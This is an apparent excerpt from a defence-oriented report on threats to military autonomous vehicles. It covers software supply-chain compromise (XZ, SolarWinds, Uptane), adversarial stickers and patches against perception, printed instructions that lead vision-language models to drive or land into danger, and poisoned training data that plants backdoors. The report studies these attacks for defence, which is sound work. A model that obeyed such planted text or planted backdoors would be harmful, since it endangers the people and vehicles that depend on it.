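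Signed releases didn't help either, because the attacker held the signing key. On the day of Freund's warning, Liguori (2024) advised readers of the same mailing list not to trust even older releases from the project's site, because Tan could have altered them and signed them again. SolarWinds' malicious update also had a valid signature. A valid signature shows who released the code, and a buyer needs other evidence that it is harmless.

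Reproducible builds are a stronger check. A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and settings always produce an identical file. Developers achieve this by removing whatever varies between machines, such as timestamps and the order of files. Several parties then build the program independently and compare hashes, and a tampered build machine will produce a different hash from the others. This could have exposed the SolarWinds attack, in which the build produced a malicious program from clean source, if the company had let someone else build its code.

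Everyone who built XZ from Tan's archive would have produced the same backdoored library, with matching hashes. The useful comparison was one step earlier, between the archive and the repository. A distribution could have regenerated the archive itself and asked Tan to explain each difference. It could also have built XZ directly from the repository, as Arch Linux began doing on 28 March; the Haiku operating system did something similar two days later. Either way, Tan would have had to put the script in the repository, where other people had a better chance of spotting it. Tan knew reproducible builds well, and the second patch, in 2021, had fixed an apparent problem with them.

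A build attestation is a signed statement of which source code went into a program and how it was built. The SLSA framework grades the build process in levels. At build level 1, the supplier provides this statement. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it, so a developer can't simply write a false one. At level 3, the service also isolates each build from the others and keeps the signing key out of reach of the project's build scripts.

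The in-toto framework covers the whole sequence of steps:

1. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps, such as testing and packaging, and who may perform each one.
2. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the hashes of the files that went in and came out.
3. The customer checks that the right people signed, and that the files leaving one step are the ones that entered the next.

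Both frameworks would have made Tan's method harder, because Tan built the releases personally. A hosted service building from the repository would not have had the altered script, and an in-toto check could have flagged the script as a file with no recorded origin. But as a maintainer, Tan could have rewritten the plan. Attestations would have forced Tan to carry out the attack where others might have seen it if they had looked.

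*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes combining several of these checks with a public log of every signature and a trial run of each module in a closed environment. For XZ Utils, the log would have shown a maintainer signing a normal release, and the trial run might also have missed the backdoor. Freund found that it stayed inactive unless the login program started it under particular conditions, and that it could detect some debugging tools.

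Limiting what a library may do would probably have helped most, because such limits work even if nobody has recognised the attack. A library normally runs with all the permissions of the program that loads it, which is how XZ, a compression tool, could interfere with logins. OpenSSH loaded XZ indirectly, through a library it needed only to send a short "started" message. Developers of the Linux service manager had already merged a change on 5 March that would have stopped that library from loading XZ, as part of a general effort to reduce dependencies. Cox notes speculation that this change hurried the attacker.

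When a program does need a library, it can run the library in a separate process without network access. If the supply trucks in the earlier example ran PackMap this way, a backdoored PackMap couldn't give an enemy remote control of a truck's computer. It could still return a false obstacle map, so the planner would need to check the map. Other components have to be isolated too. *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, an analysis by the Linux news site LWN, argues that the XZ attacker would have picked another route if this one had been closed.

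### How Uptane protects the update channel

Uptane is an open standard for protecting finished software on its way from the supplier to the vehicle. It was written for cars and trucks, but it lists military ground vehicles and autonomous aircraft as possible further uses. It assumes that attackers will eventually break into a server or steal a key, and is designed to limit the damage.

Uptane uses two servers, called repositories. The Image repository stores the programs and a signed description of each one, including its hash. People sign these descriptions with offline keys, which they might keep on a USB stick in a safe. The Director repository selects which program each vehicle gets. It has to respond to vehicles at any hour, so it signs automatically with online keys stored on the server.

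To start an update, a supply truck sends the Director a signed list of the software on each of its control units. The Director compares the list with its own records, chooses the programs to install and signs the instruction. The truck then fetches the description of each program from the Image repository and checks that it matches the Director's version. It downloads each program, calculates its hash and installs it only if all the checks pass.

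An enemy who breaks into the Director and takes its online keys can sign instructions that look genuine, but can't make the truck's main update computer accept a malicious program, because the Image repository has no matching description. The enemy can still withhold a security fix or order a combination of genuine programs that don't work together, and either could strand a convoy.

Small control units are a weak point because Uptane lets those with slow processors perform only partial verification, which checks the Director's signature alone. An attacker who has stolen the Director's key and can send messages on the truck's internal network could install malicious software on these units. A program office should therefore find out whether the brake or steering controller uses partial verification.

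The damage from other thefts depends on how many signatures the vehicle demands. The table uses the example numbers in Uptane's deployment advice.

| What the attacker steals | What the attacker can do | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The Director's online keys | Withhold updates or order a bad mix of genuine programs | Full verification blocks altered programs |
| One supplier's signing key | Sign a malicious program for that supplier's units | The attacker must also publish it in the Image repository and get the Director to select it |
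| One of four main Image keys | Nothing with that key alone | The vehicle requires three signatures |
| One of eight root keys, which authorise all the others | Nothing with that key alone | The vehicle requires five signatures |
| One control unit's own key | Send false reports about its software | Other units have different keys |

Recovering from a break-in at the Director is harder for an army than for a carmaker. The holders of the offline root keys can cancel the stolen keys and issue new ones, but Uptane also recommends considering a manual update and safety inspection of every vehicle. A carmaker can arrange this through its dealers, while an army would have to bring its trucks back from the field or send technicians to them.

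Uptane protects a program only after receiving the finished version. The standard's scope excludes malware inside a trusted package and attacks on the build system, so the XZ backdoor and the SolarWinds update would have passed its checks. The standard recommends pairing Uptane with tools such as in-toto.

### Old software and vehicles out of contact

In a rollback attack, an enemy gets a vehicle to reinstall an older, genuine program that has a known flaw. For example, release 8 of the truck's radio software might fix the flawed PackMap in release 7, but release 7 would still have a valid signature. Uptane attaches a counter to each program, and a truck with release 8 rejects any program with a lower counter, even if the enemy holds the Director's keys.

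The counter is a recommendation, and it works only if the supplier raises it. It also makes it harder to return to an older release for legitimate reasons. If release 8 makes the trucks brake at shadows, the supplier has to use the offline keys to sign the old software again with a higher counter number. Uptane describes the extra work as worthwhile.

*Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019) cites two earlier papers that judged Uptane open to rollback attacks. Lorch, Larraz and colleagues examined the framework with automated proof tools in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* (2024). According to *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025), their analysis found all five known vulnerabilities and six new ones. The standards body accepted the findings and suggested changes to the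 specification.

If a vehicle has been out of contact for months, the suppliers may have replaced their keys, so the vehicle has to fetch each missed version of the key list in order. It accepts a new list only if enough holders of the old root keys and enough holders of the new ones have signed it. The servers must therefore keep every old list for as long as any vehicle might need it.

Signed instructions also expire, to stop an enemy from presenting an old one as current. Uptane suggests about a day for most of the Director's files. A technician who carries an update to a forward unit by hand could easily take longer. Toradex's *Offline Signing Keys*, the documentation for a commercial Uptane-based service, suggests long expiry times for offline updates and perhaps 30 days for updates over a network. But the longer an instruction remains valid, the longer an enemy can exploit it. The counter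 wouldn't stop a truck with release 6 from accepting an outdated release 7, because 7 is still higher than 6. Before installing, the technician should confirm the current release number through a separate channel.

All of this depends on the truck's clock being correct. An enemy who sets the clock forward can stop updates by making every instruction look expired, while a slow clock makes expired instructions look valid. Uptane advises against using civilian GPS as a clock because false signals are common. Encrypted military signals are harder to fake, but a jammed receiver can't provide the time, so a military vehicle needs a reliable clock of its own.

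The Uptane standard doesn't cover physical tampering, so the capture of a vehicle is outside its scope. It does warn that an attacker can compare two versions of a program to find the flaw that the newer one fixes. An enemy who captured one patched truck and one unpatched truck could do this, then attack trucks that haven't yet received the update.

### The dispute over foreign maintainers

The XZ case has strengthened calls to check who maintains code as well as what it does. In 2025, the security company Hunted Labs reported on two libraries in software used by the US defence department. Easyjson, which converts data between formats, appears to be maintained entirely by developers in Moscow, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Widely used Easyjson tool tied to Russia's VK poses national security risk*. Easyjson came from VK, a Russian technology company whose chief executive has been under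 US sanctions since 2022. Today's General Counsel's *Department of Defense is Relying on Russian-Maintained Node.js Tool* (2025) reported that fast-glob, which finds files by name, has more than 79 million downloads a week and a single maintainer, who lives in Russia and works for the internet company Yandex.

Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, cited XZ and fast-glob in a letter to the National Cyber Director on 17 December 2025. He asked the government to "track contributions from developers in adversary nations" (Sen. Tom Cotton's office, 2025). *Hiding in Plain Sight* makes a narrower proposal, that program offices review the ownership and control of open-source projects only for their most critical systems, with help from counterintelligence staff. Its example is a drone that processes camera images with OpenCV, a popular vision library, and the hundreds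 of other packages OpenCV depends on. The United States already restricts drones by country of origin, but a library has no single country of origin because its contributors are in many countries.

The best argument for these checks is that a government can pressure people within its reach. Jia Tan spent more than two years earning control of XZ. An intelligence service that could order an existing maintainer to publish a bad update would need far less time, and the maintainer's long, honest record would make the update look more trustworthy.

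Critics of judging code by origin reply that verifiable builds and careful review matter more. Neither easyjson nor fast-glob is known to contain anything malicious. Nationality is also easy to fake, since online contributors can invent a name and home country. It would have been unclear whether a rule against Russian or Chinese contributors applied to Jia Tan, whose real identity nobody knew. Attackers can take over projects run by people in friendly countries too. *Amazon uncovers broad North Korean hacking campaign against open-source software* (DiMolfetta, July 2026) reported that Amazon had linked one North Korean group to four compromises since 2025.

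Government participants at a July 2025 meeting took a position between the two. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that they based their trust in open-source software mainly on the code and the process that delivers it, but still wanted to know who was involved. It seems more sensible to use nationality this way, as a reason to examine a library more closely, without treating a domestic address as proof of safety. The number of maintainers deserves at least as much attention, because XZ and fast-glob each depended heavily on one person, and an overworked volunteer in any country is vulnerable to pressure.

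A program office that finds easyjson in a vehicle can keep using a version its engineers have reviewed and built. The maintainers in Moscow then can't change the vehicle's software by publishing a new release. The office must still watch for security fixes and review each one before adopting it, which takes staff time for every library it treats this way.

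## Road signs and objects altered to mislead vehicle perception

Evasion attacks alter the scene in front of a vehicle's cameras without changing its files, so signatures, build records and update checks don't stop them. Researchers have studied these attacks for more than a decade, mostly on civilian cars and small drones. Reported success rates range from 0% to 100%, and much of the difference comes from whether researchers tested a detector alone or a complete vehicle.

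### The mathematics of a small change

In its standard form, the attacker's problem is to find the change δ that achieves

max L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, written as a list of each pixel's colour values. The trained model is f, and y is the correct answer, such as "stop sign". The change δ (delta) is a second list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the first. The loss L measures how wrong the model's output is. Training made the loss small on ordinary images, and the attacker wants it large. The size of the change is ‖δ‖, and ε (epsilon) is the limit on that size. A common measure of size is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

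Faint changes to an image can have a large effect when many of them add up. Suppose the score for "stop sign" were a weighted sum of the 921,600 values in a 640 by 480 colour image, with weights of about 0.001. On a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker could shift every value by 0.01 in whichever direction lowered the score. The score would drop by about 9, although nobody would notice a shift of 0.01 in the picture. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they often behave much like one for small changes.

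An attacker using a sticker leaves most of the image alone and changes one region as much as the printer allows, so the main limit is the area changed rather than how much each pixel changes. Several defences fail against stickers for this reason.

A physical attack also has to work while the camera moves. As a car approaches a sign, the sign grows from a few pixels across to hundreds, its outline skews and the light on it may change. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists further obstacles: cameras miss very faint changes, printers can't reproduce every colour, and the attacker can't control the background. One fixed pattern has to keep the classifier's loss high across all these views, which is why physical attacks tend to use bold, visible patterns.

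Attackers often don't have the target model, but an attack prepared on a different model may still work. Models trained for the same task on similar pictures tend to rely on similar features, so a pattern that disrupts those features in one model can disrupt them in another. Researchers call this transfer. An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the model's internals and black-box if the attacker can see only its outputs or has to rely on transfer.

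### The stop-sign stickers

Eykholt's team published the best-known physical attack at a computer-vision conference in 2018. The team trained one sign classifier on American signs, which was right on 91% of ordinary test images, and another mainly on German signs, which was right on 95.7%. It then put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make the first classifier label it a 45 mph speed limit sign.

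In the laboratory tests, the team photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. An abstract sticker design succeeded in all 15, and one that imitated graffiti succeeded in two thirds. Some of these successes were narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the classifier assigned 37% confidence to the speed limit sign and 31% to the stop sign.

In the drive-by test, a phone mounted on a car traveling at up to 20 mph filmed the sign from about 250 feet away until the car passed it. The classifier mistook the sign with the abstract stickers for a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the sampled frames. It made the same mistake in every sampled frame when a subtly altered poster covered the sign, and in none when the sign was unaltered.

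Eykholt's team had built the classifiers themselves, and they cropped the sign out of each image by hand before classifying it. When they cropped less precisely, the average success rate against the American classifier dropped to 70%. A car must first use a detector to find the sign in the whole scene, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection. Eykholt's team later fooled a popular detector, YOLO, with a revised version of the attack. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against the sign recognition of one commercial car in real driving.

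### Tests on commercial cars

One car's failure is weak evidence of how other cars will respond. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector: RP2, the Eykholt team's method, and two later attacks, SIB and FTE. They prepared each attack on two publicly available detectors, then printed versions for stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Not every car recognises both signs, so this made 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector.

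The team drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, the speed limit in the rooftop car park where it ran the tests. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to show the driver the sign when the driver needed it. Only two of the 30 combinations succeeded, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. Those two worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer to other models.

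Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems high, since it counts every car sold by five brands and the team tested one model from each of four brands.

Three of the four cars tested also store signs in memory. In one test, the researchers showed a car a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. The car still treated the sign as present. An attack that hides a sign from these cars therefore has to work during the whole approach, because a single clear second may be enough for the car to store the sign. Faking a sign is easier, since the attack only has to work for one second.

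A car's approach to a sign can be divided into m stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign it detects. If an attack has an independent probability q of succeeding in each stretch, it hides a real sign with probability qᵐ, because it must succeed in every stretch, and makes a false sign appear with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ, because one success is enough. With q = 0.5 and five stretches, hiding works about 3% of the time and faking about 97%.

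Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to white-box tests with printed stop signs. The table shows how much an attack's average success per frame can overstate its effect on a car that remembers signs it has already detected.

| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

SIB has versions for hiding a sign and for faking one. When the team transferred them to six other detectors, hiding succeeded an estimated 12.4% of the time and faking an estimated 64.2%.

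But memory alone can't explain the attacks' low success rate on real cars. The one car without a memory resisted all six attacks, and the car that failed to resist had a memory. Differences between the carmakers' detectors and the two public ones probably matter at least as much.

Military vehicles encounter few traffic signs off-road, but the same reasoning applies to obstacles. If a supply truck keeps each obstacle on its map until it has driven past, an attacker would find it hard to make the truck lose track of a real obstacle but comparatively easy to stop it with a false one.

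### From a wrong detection to a wrong manoeuvre

When DARPA (2019) launched its research program on these attacks, it used the altered stop sign as its example and stated that a self-driving car would accelerate through the junction. Eykholt's team, however, had filmed the sign on a phone from a car with a human driver, and the classifier did not control the car. In a self-driving car, the effect of a missed sign depends on the tracker, the planner and the brakes.

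A tracker links detections from one frame to the next. With the settings used in Baidu's Apollo, the tracker starts following an object after four consecutive detections and drops it only after six consecutive misses. Short gaps in detection therefore never reach the planner.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks that hide stop signs from a detector also keep a car from stopping. They filmed printed attack signs on a real road at distances from 45 metres down to 4 and recorded how often each detector missed them. They then made a simulated car miss its stop signs at the same rates, while a tracker, Apollo's planner and ordinary steering and speed controls handled the rest of the driving. The most effective attack hid the sign from its detector 71% of the time, but the simulated car stopped properly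 in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with all five pairings of attack and detector. The attacks worked best at long range, where the sign is small in the image. As the car came closer, the detector picked up the sign again while there was still room to brake.

The team then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances at which the car has to decide whether to stop. The new signs made the car overrun the stop line in about 70% of runs on average. The earlier result of 0% therefore applies only to attacks that don't account for tracking.

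Braking ability also affected whether the attacks worked. At 35 mph, a car that decelerates at 6 m/s² stops in about 20 metres, while one that decelerates at 3.4 m/s² needs about 36. With Apollo's tracker settings, one of the original attacks never worked on the first car but made the second run the sign in 20% of trials. The second car has to recognise the sign from farther away, where the attack is stronger. The detector missed the sign in 96% of frames at 30 to 35 metres, but in only 12% at 20 to 25 metres. A heavily loaded truck is therefore likely to be more vulnerable than a car with identical software.

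Tracking gave pedestrians less protection. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, a published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from detectors led to collisions in about 47% of runs in its original form and 82% after it was redesigned. A planner could reduce collisions by slowing down whenever a person vanishes from the middle of a scene, but it would also slow down for ordinary detector errors. A separate runtime monitor can also limit the damage if it has another way of sensing the obstacle.

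Small drones have fewer steps between detection and movement. A drone that follows a person usually keeps the person's outline the same size in its image, flying closer if the outline shrinks. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploits this with a patterned umbrella. The tracker's box shrinks to a small part of the umbrella, so the controller flies the drone closer as if the person had walked away, with no planner to check whether the approach makes sense.

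The team tested three consumer drones in ten flights each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, which started 12 metres away, came within the 9-metre range of a net gun in 60% of flights but never crashed. The lighter DJI Neo and HoverAir X1, which normally follow at about 2 metres, came within half a metre, close enough to crash, in 60% and 80% of flights respectively. Xie and colleagues suspect that the lighter drones lack the Mini's check on the tracker's state.

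The attack again transferred poorly. Only one of the team's umbrella patterns worked on the commercial drones, and it happened to resemble a standing person. With full knowledge of the tracking model, the team brought its own drone within 9 metres in every trial, although for safety an experimenter carried the drone along the ground and followed its commands by hand. An army that captures one drone of a type would be much closer to having full knowledge of the model than to attacking an unfamiliar one.

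### Cameras combined with lidar or radar

Larger autonomous vehicles usually combine data from several sensors, a method called sensor fusion. Ink on a flat sign doesn't change the distances that lidar measures, so a second sensor ought to reveal the deception. How much it helps depends on how the vehicle combines the data. If the vehicle brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker must fool both sensors to hide an obstacle but only one to invent an obstacle. If both sensors have to agree, hiding an obstacle requires fooling only one sensor, while inventing one requires fooling both. Many current systems merge the data inside a learned network, whose behavior neither rule describes exactly.

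The experiments show that sensor fusion makes attacks harder but does not rule them out. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, Cao and colleagues made 3D-printed objects in 2021 that misled cameras and lidar at the same time and evaded every fusion detector they tried. The survey also describes a 2022 attack in which another team sent false signals to the lidar and compromised all eight perception algorithms tested, including some that also used a camera. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) acknowledges that attacking all sensors at once is harder than attacking one, but its computer-designed objects carried over between camera-only detectors and detectors that combined a camera with lidar, and its method needed only the detectors' confidence scores.

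In the most recent tests, reported in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and Nguyen (2026) measured five systems that combine a camera with radar. Despite the radar, moderate changes to the camera image severely degraded both object detection and distance estimates, which suggests that these networks rely heavily on the camera. The team recommends estimating each sensor's reliability separately, checking the sensors against each other and switching to a fallback when one deteriorates badly. On a military vehicle, dust, smoke and mud on the lens would also trigger these checks, so engineers would have to decide how many unnecessary stops a convoy can tolerate.

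### Vehicles that can read

Some newer vehicles decide what to do next using a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three such models in a simulator. They placed patterned patches on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing and on a billboard beside a motorway. The patches increased the share of frames in which the models recommended the unsafe action from between 3.8% and 6.3% to between 73.5% and 76.0%.

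The errors also lasted for 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive sampled frames. At one frame every half second, that is three to four seconds, too long for a vote over a few frames to filter out. Each patch required about 6,000 queries to a model, so a supplier could make patches harder to prepare by limiting access, at least until an enemy captured a vehicle. The success rates count recommendations rather than collisions, and the stop-sign simulations show how much the two rates can differ.

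An attacker may be able to mislead a vehicle with a readable instruction instead of a disguised pattern. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put a printed sign on or beside an obstacle in front of a small robot car. The sign gave a plain instruction to proceed, and they chose its wording and appearance carefully because many simple signs had failed. Given photographs from the robot's position, OpenAI's GPT-4o output a command to proceed in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the obstacle, 92.5% with the sign beside it, and 4.3% without a sign. For InternVL, an openly available model, the rates were 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4%, respectively. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its rates may not hold for current models.

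In one case, GPT-4o's explanation included the risk that moving forward could cause a collision, but also listed the sign as a reason to think it safe. Burbano and colleagues also simulated a drone's complete emergency landing. Without a sign, the drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. When the team put a sign on the debris-covered roof declaring it safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

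The mathematics of small changes barely applies to these signs, because the model reads their text correctly. It errs by treating the text as an order from someone entitled to give one. Burbano and colleagues doubt that authentication can solve this, because a vehicle on a public street has to respond to strangers such as road workers. Far fewer people may command a military vehicle, so it is more practical for one to accept orders only through an authenticated channel. It would still have to read some signs, including minefield markings, which an enemy can also paint.

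### Adversarial training and a guarantee with a radius

The most direct defence is adversarial training. At each step, the developer takes a batch of training images, searches for small changes that raise the model's loss, and adjusts the model to give the correct answers on the changed images. In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

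where f now depends on θ and the average runs over the training images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from before. If the search takes ten steps, each round of training costs roughly eleven times as much as usual. The resulting model tends to be less accurate on ordinary images. It also resists mainly the kind of change it was trained on, so training against faint changes over the whole image gives little assurance about stickers. And nothing is proved: a stronger search may find a change that the developer's search missed.

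Randomised smoothing does offer a proof. The vehicle's computer makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma). It classifies every copy and takes the most common answer. If a noisy copy yields that answer with probability p, then no change with a Euclidean norm below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(0.9), for example, is about 1.28, because 90% of a standard normal distribution lies below 1.28. The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the old cloud and the new one overlap, so a 90% majority can't suddenly fall below half. In practice the computer estimates p from a sample and uses a cautious lower value, so the guarantee holds with a stated level of confidence.

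With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, the radius is

R = 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64

Now consider a sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels. With three colours, it affects 7,500 values. If it changes each by 0.5, its norm is

√(7,500 × 0.5²) ≈ 43

The sticker is nearly 70 times larger than the guarantee allows. Spread over the same 7,500 values, the allowed change of 0.64 would shift each by about two of the 256 brightness levels, which is far too faint for a useful printed sticker. Raising σ doesn't help, because covering the sticker at p = 0.9 would take a σ of about 34, and noise that strong would completely obscure the image. The proof therefore gives no protection against the sticker, although the sticker may still fail to mislead the vehicle.

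The method is also slow. A vehicle that classified 100 noisy copies of each image at 20 frames a second would have to run its model 2,000 times a second.

### Defences made for patches

Some defences assume that the attacker completely controls one region of the image. One such defence classifies many narrow strips of the image separately and chooses the class predicted by the most strips. For example, an image 200 pixels wide can be divided into 200 overlapping strips, each 20 pixels wide and starting one pixel further along, with the last ones wrapping round to the left edge. A patch 50 pixels wide can touch at most 50 + 20 − 1 = 69 strips. In the worst case, all 69 switch from the leading class to the runner-up, and each switch reduces the lead by two. A lead of more than 138 strips, such as 175 to 25, is therefore safe whatever the attacker prints on the patch.

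This guarantee covers the sticker that defeated randomised smoothing, but it requires 200 classifications per image. Accuracy also falls, because a narrow strip may show too little of a distant object to identify it. The developer has to assume a maximum patch size in advance, and if an attacker covers the whole sign with a poster, no unaltered strips of the sign remain to outvote the altered ones. Defences that need less computation look for a suspicious region and blank it out, but they offer no guarantee and can erase a real sign that looks unusual.

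Drones that follow people are even harder to protect. Xie and colleagues note that most adversarial training and certified defences are designed for classifiers, and they knew of none designed for this kind of tracking. One published method cleans each frame before tracking, but it takes so long that the drone might lose its target.

The team also tested three defences that look for inconsistent behaviour. PercepGuard checks whether a tracked box moves like the object it is supposed to contain. It flagged 60.7% of the first umbrella attacks, but only 2.8% after the team adapted the pattern to evade it. VOGUES, which compares the tracker with a separate detector and a model of human poses, flagged 52.4% of the adapted attacks but also 66.3% of ordinary umbrellas, so an operator would soon learn to ignore it. VisionGuard missed the attack at every setting the team tried.

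A defence on a car can be useful even if it fails in some frames. Wang and colleagues note in their study of commercial cars that a car that keeps detected signs in memory needs only one clear view of a sign to defeat an attempt to hide it. With fake signs, however, the defence has to reject the sign every time.

### What GARD produced and what SABER tests

In 2019, DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a program it set up because existing defences were designed for specific attacks known in advance. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, attackers were overcoming stronger defences while needing less and less knowledge of the model.

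The program's most visible results are testing tools. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a testbed in which researchers run a defence repeatedly against known attacks in varied scenarios. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that other researchers started and GARD developed further. ExecutiveGov (2021) reported that GARD also used APRICOT, a public collection of real-world patch attacks for testing defences. Matt Turek of DARPA told ClearanceJobs (2024) that the program had also created new algorithms, some with researchers at Google.

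DARPA passed some of the tools to the US defence department's Chief Digital and AI Office, according to DefenseScoop (2024), and planned to wind GARD down in fiscal year 2024. Turek called GARD's defences state of the art. Shared tests improve on each developer choosing its own, but a good result in Armory covers only the attacks included in it. PercepGuard's fall from 60.7% to 2.8% shows how badly a defence can fail once an attacker has studied it.

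GARD's tools and the civilian experiments do not establish how these attacks would work in combat. Researchers usually test physical attacks under "relatively pristine control compared to what might be expected on a battlefield", as DARPA puts it, and the operational risks to military AI systems "remain largely unknown". Mud, camouflage nets and bad light could ruin a printed pattern, but they could also make the detector less certain and therefore easier to fool.

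A later DARPA program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to measure how weaknesses in AI systems affect operations, which most detector studies leave out. According to DARPA, program manager Nathaniel Bastian said that nobody had a well-developed way to assess AI systems already in the field. DARPA's solicitation, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, calls for a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission, to test autonomous ground and air systems and measure these effects.

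The test systems are a ground vehicle from RACER, DARPA's program for fast off-road driving, with colour cameras and lidar, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA tells bidders that the red team will have to consider several sensors at once. DARPA will also vary how much the team knows about each system, which should show how much an enemy gains by capturing a vehicle. The gap between white-box and black-box results makes this question urgent. The red team will combine physical attacks with conventional hacking and attacks on training data.

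SABER is still at an early stage. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract to develop techniques and tools for the red team. A program office that has to accept a vehicle before SABER reports its results can still ask the contractor to have people who know how the vehicle's tracker works test altered objects against the complete vehicle, at its real speed and braking distance. The civilian studies show that such tests are feasible.

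## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in supplied models

An attacker who can interfere with a model's training can choose a pattern, even something as ordinary as a sticky note, and have the model learn to respond to it. This is easier than altering a road sign to mislead a model that is already trained, which requires finding a pattern that happens to work on that model and may fail on another make of vehicle.

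In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors in detectors of American traffic signs by poisoning the training data. They started from a public dataset of 8,612 images and added copies of some of them with a picture about the size of a Post-it note pasted onto the sign. The picture was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. They labelled the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs and trained one detector for each picture.

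A detector trained on clean data classified 90.0% of ordinary test signs correctly, compared with 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the three backdoored detectors. When stop signs carried the trigger mark, the backdoored detectors labelled between 90.3% and 94.2% of them as speed-limit signs. A careful buyer might have noticed that the detector triggered by a bomb image was only 76.3% accurate on ordinary speed-limit signs, but only by comparing it with a clean detector, which scored 88.3%.

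The team also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is weak evidence that the attack would keep working as a vehicle approaches the sign. *BadDet+* (2026) cites later work showing that backdoors trained on digitally added marks transfer poorly to physical objects such as traffic signs, although including photographs of the real mark in the training data helps.

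### How a backdoor gets in and what it survives

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on the training images. If marked stop signs carry the label "speed limit", the model can reduce those errors by treating the mark as evidence of a speed-limit sign. Most of the data consists of unmarked signs, so the model still has to classify those correctly. Gu and colleagues found that some groups of neurons in their backdoored detectors became active only when the mark was present.

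Someone who supplies only data, such as a labelling contractor or anyone who uploads pictures to a public collection, can plant a backdoor this way. False labels are not always necessary. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes "clean-label" attacks, in which every poisoned image looks correctly labelled. It also describes attacks that use something already in the scene as the trigger, such as a red car, so that the attacker changes labels but never edits a picture. IARPA (2024), the US intelligence community's research agency, gives the military example of a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. Its trigger could be something that exists naturally but appears only when the adversary wants it to.

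A company hired to train the model has much more control. It can change the data, the training settings or the finished weights, and it can build malicious behaviour into the model's structure. A buyer who downloads a pretrained model is exposed to everything its publisher did and usually can't see the training data.

Buyers often train a downloaded model further on their own images, a step called fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues tested whether this removes a backdoor by adapting a backdoored detector of American traffic signs to Swedish ones. They kept the layers that extract visual features and retrained only the final layers, using clean data. The adapted detector correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs but only 61.6% of signs marked with the backdoor's trigger, while a detector adapted from a clean model scored 70.2% on marked signs. The backdoor therefore survived, but it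 now reduced accuracy on marked signs generally instead of causing a specific wrong answer. When the team amplified the backdoor neurons twentyfold before the adaptation, accuracy on marked signs fell to 45.1%, and accuracy on ordinary signs also dropped somewhat.

An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) placed one in the parts of a robot-control model that fine-tuning barely changes, and the backdoor stayed largely intact after the user fine-tuned the model on clean data. Training from random starting weights would remove such a backdoor, provided the new training data is clean.

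### Why acceptance tests miss it

Suppose a trigger turns up by chance in one camera image in 100,000. The probability that a test of n independent images includes it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

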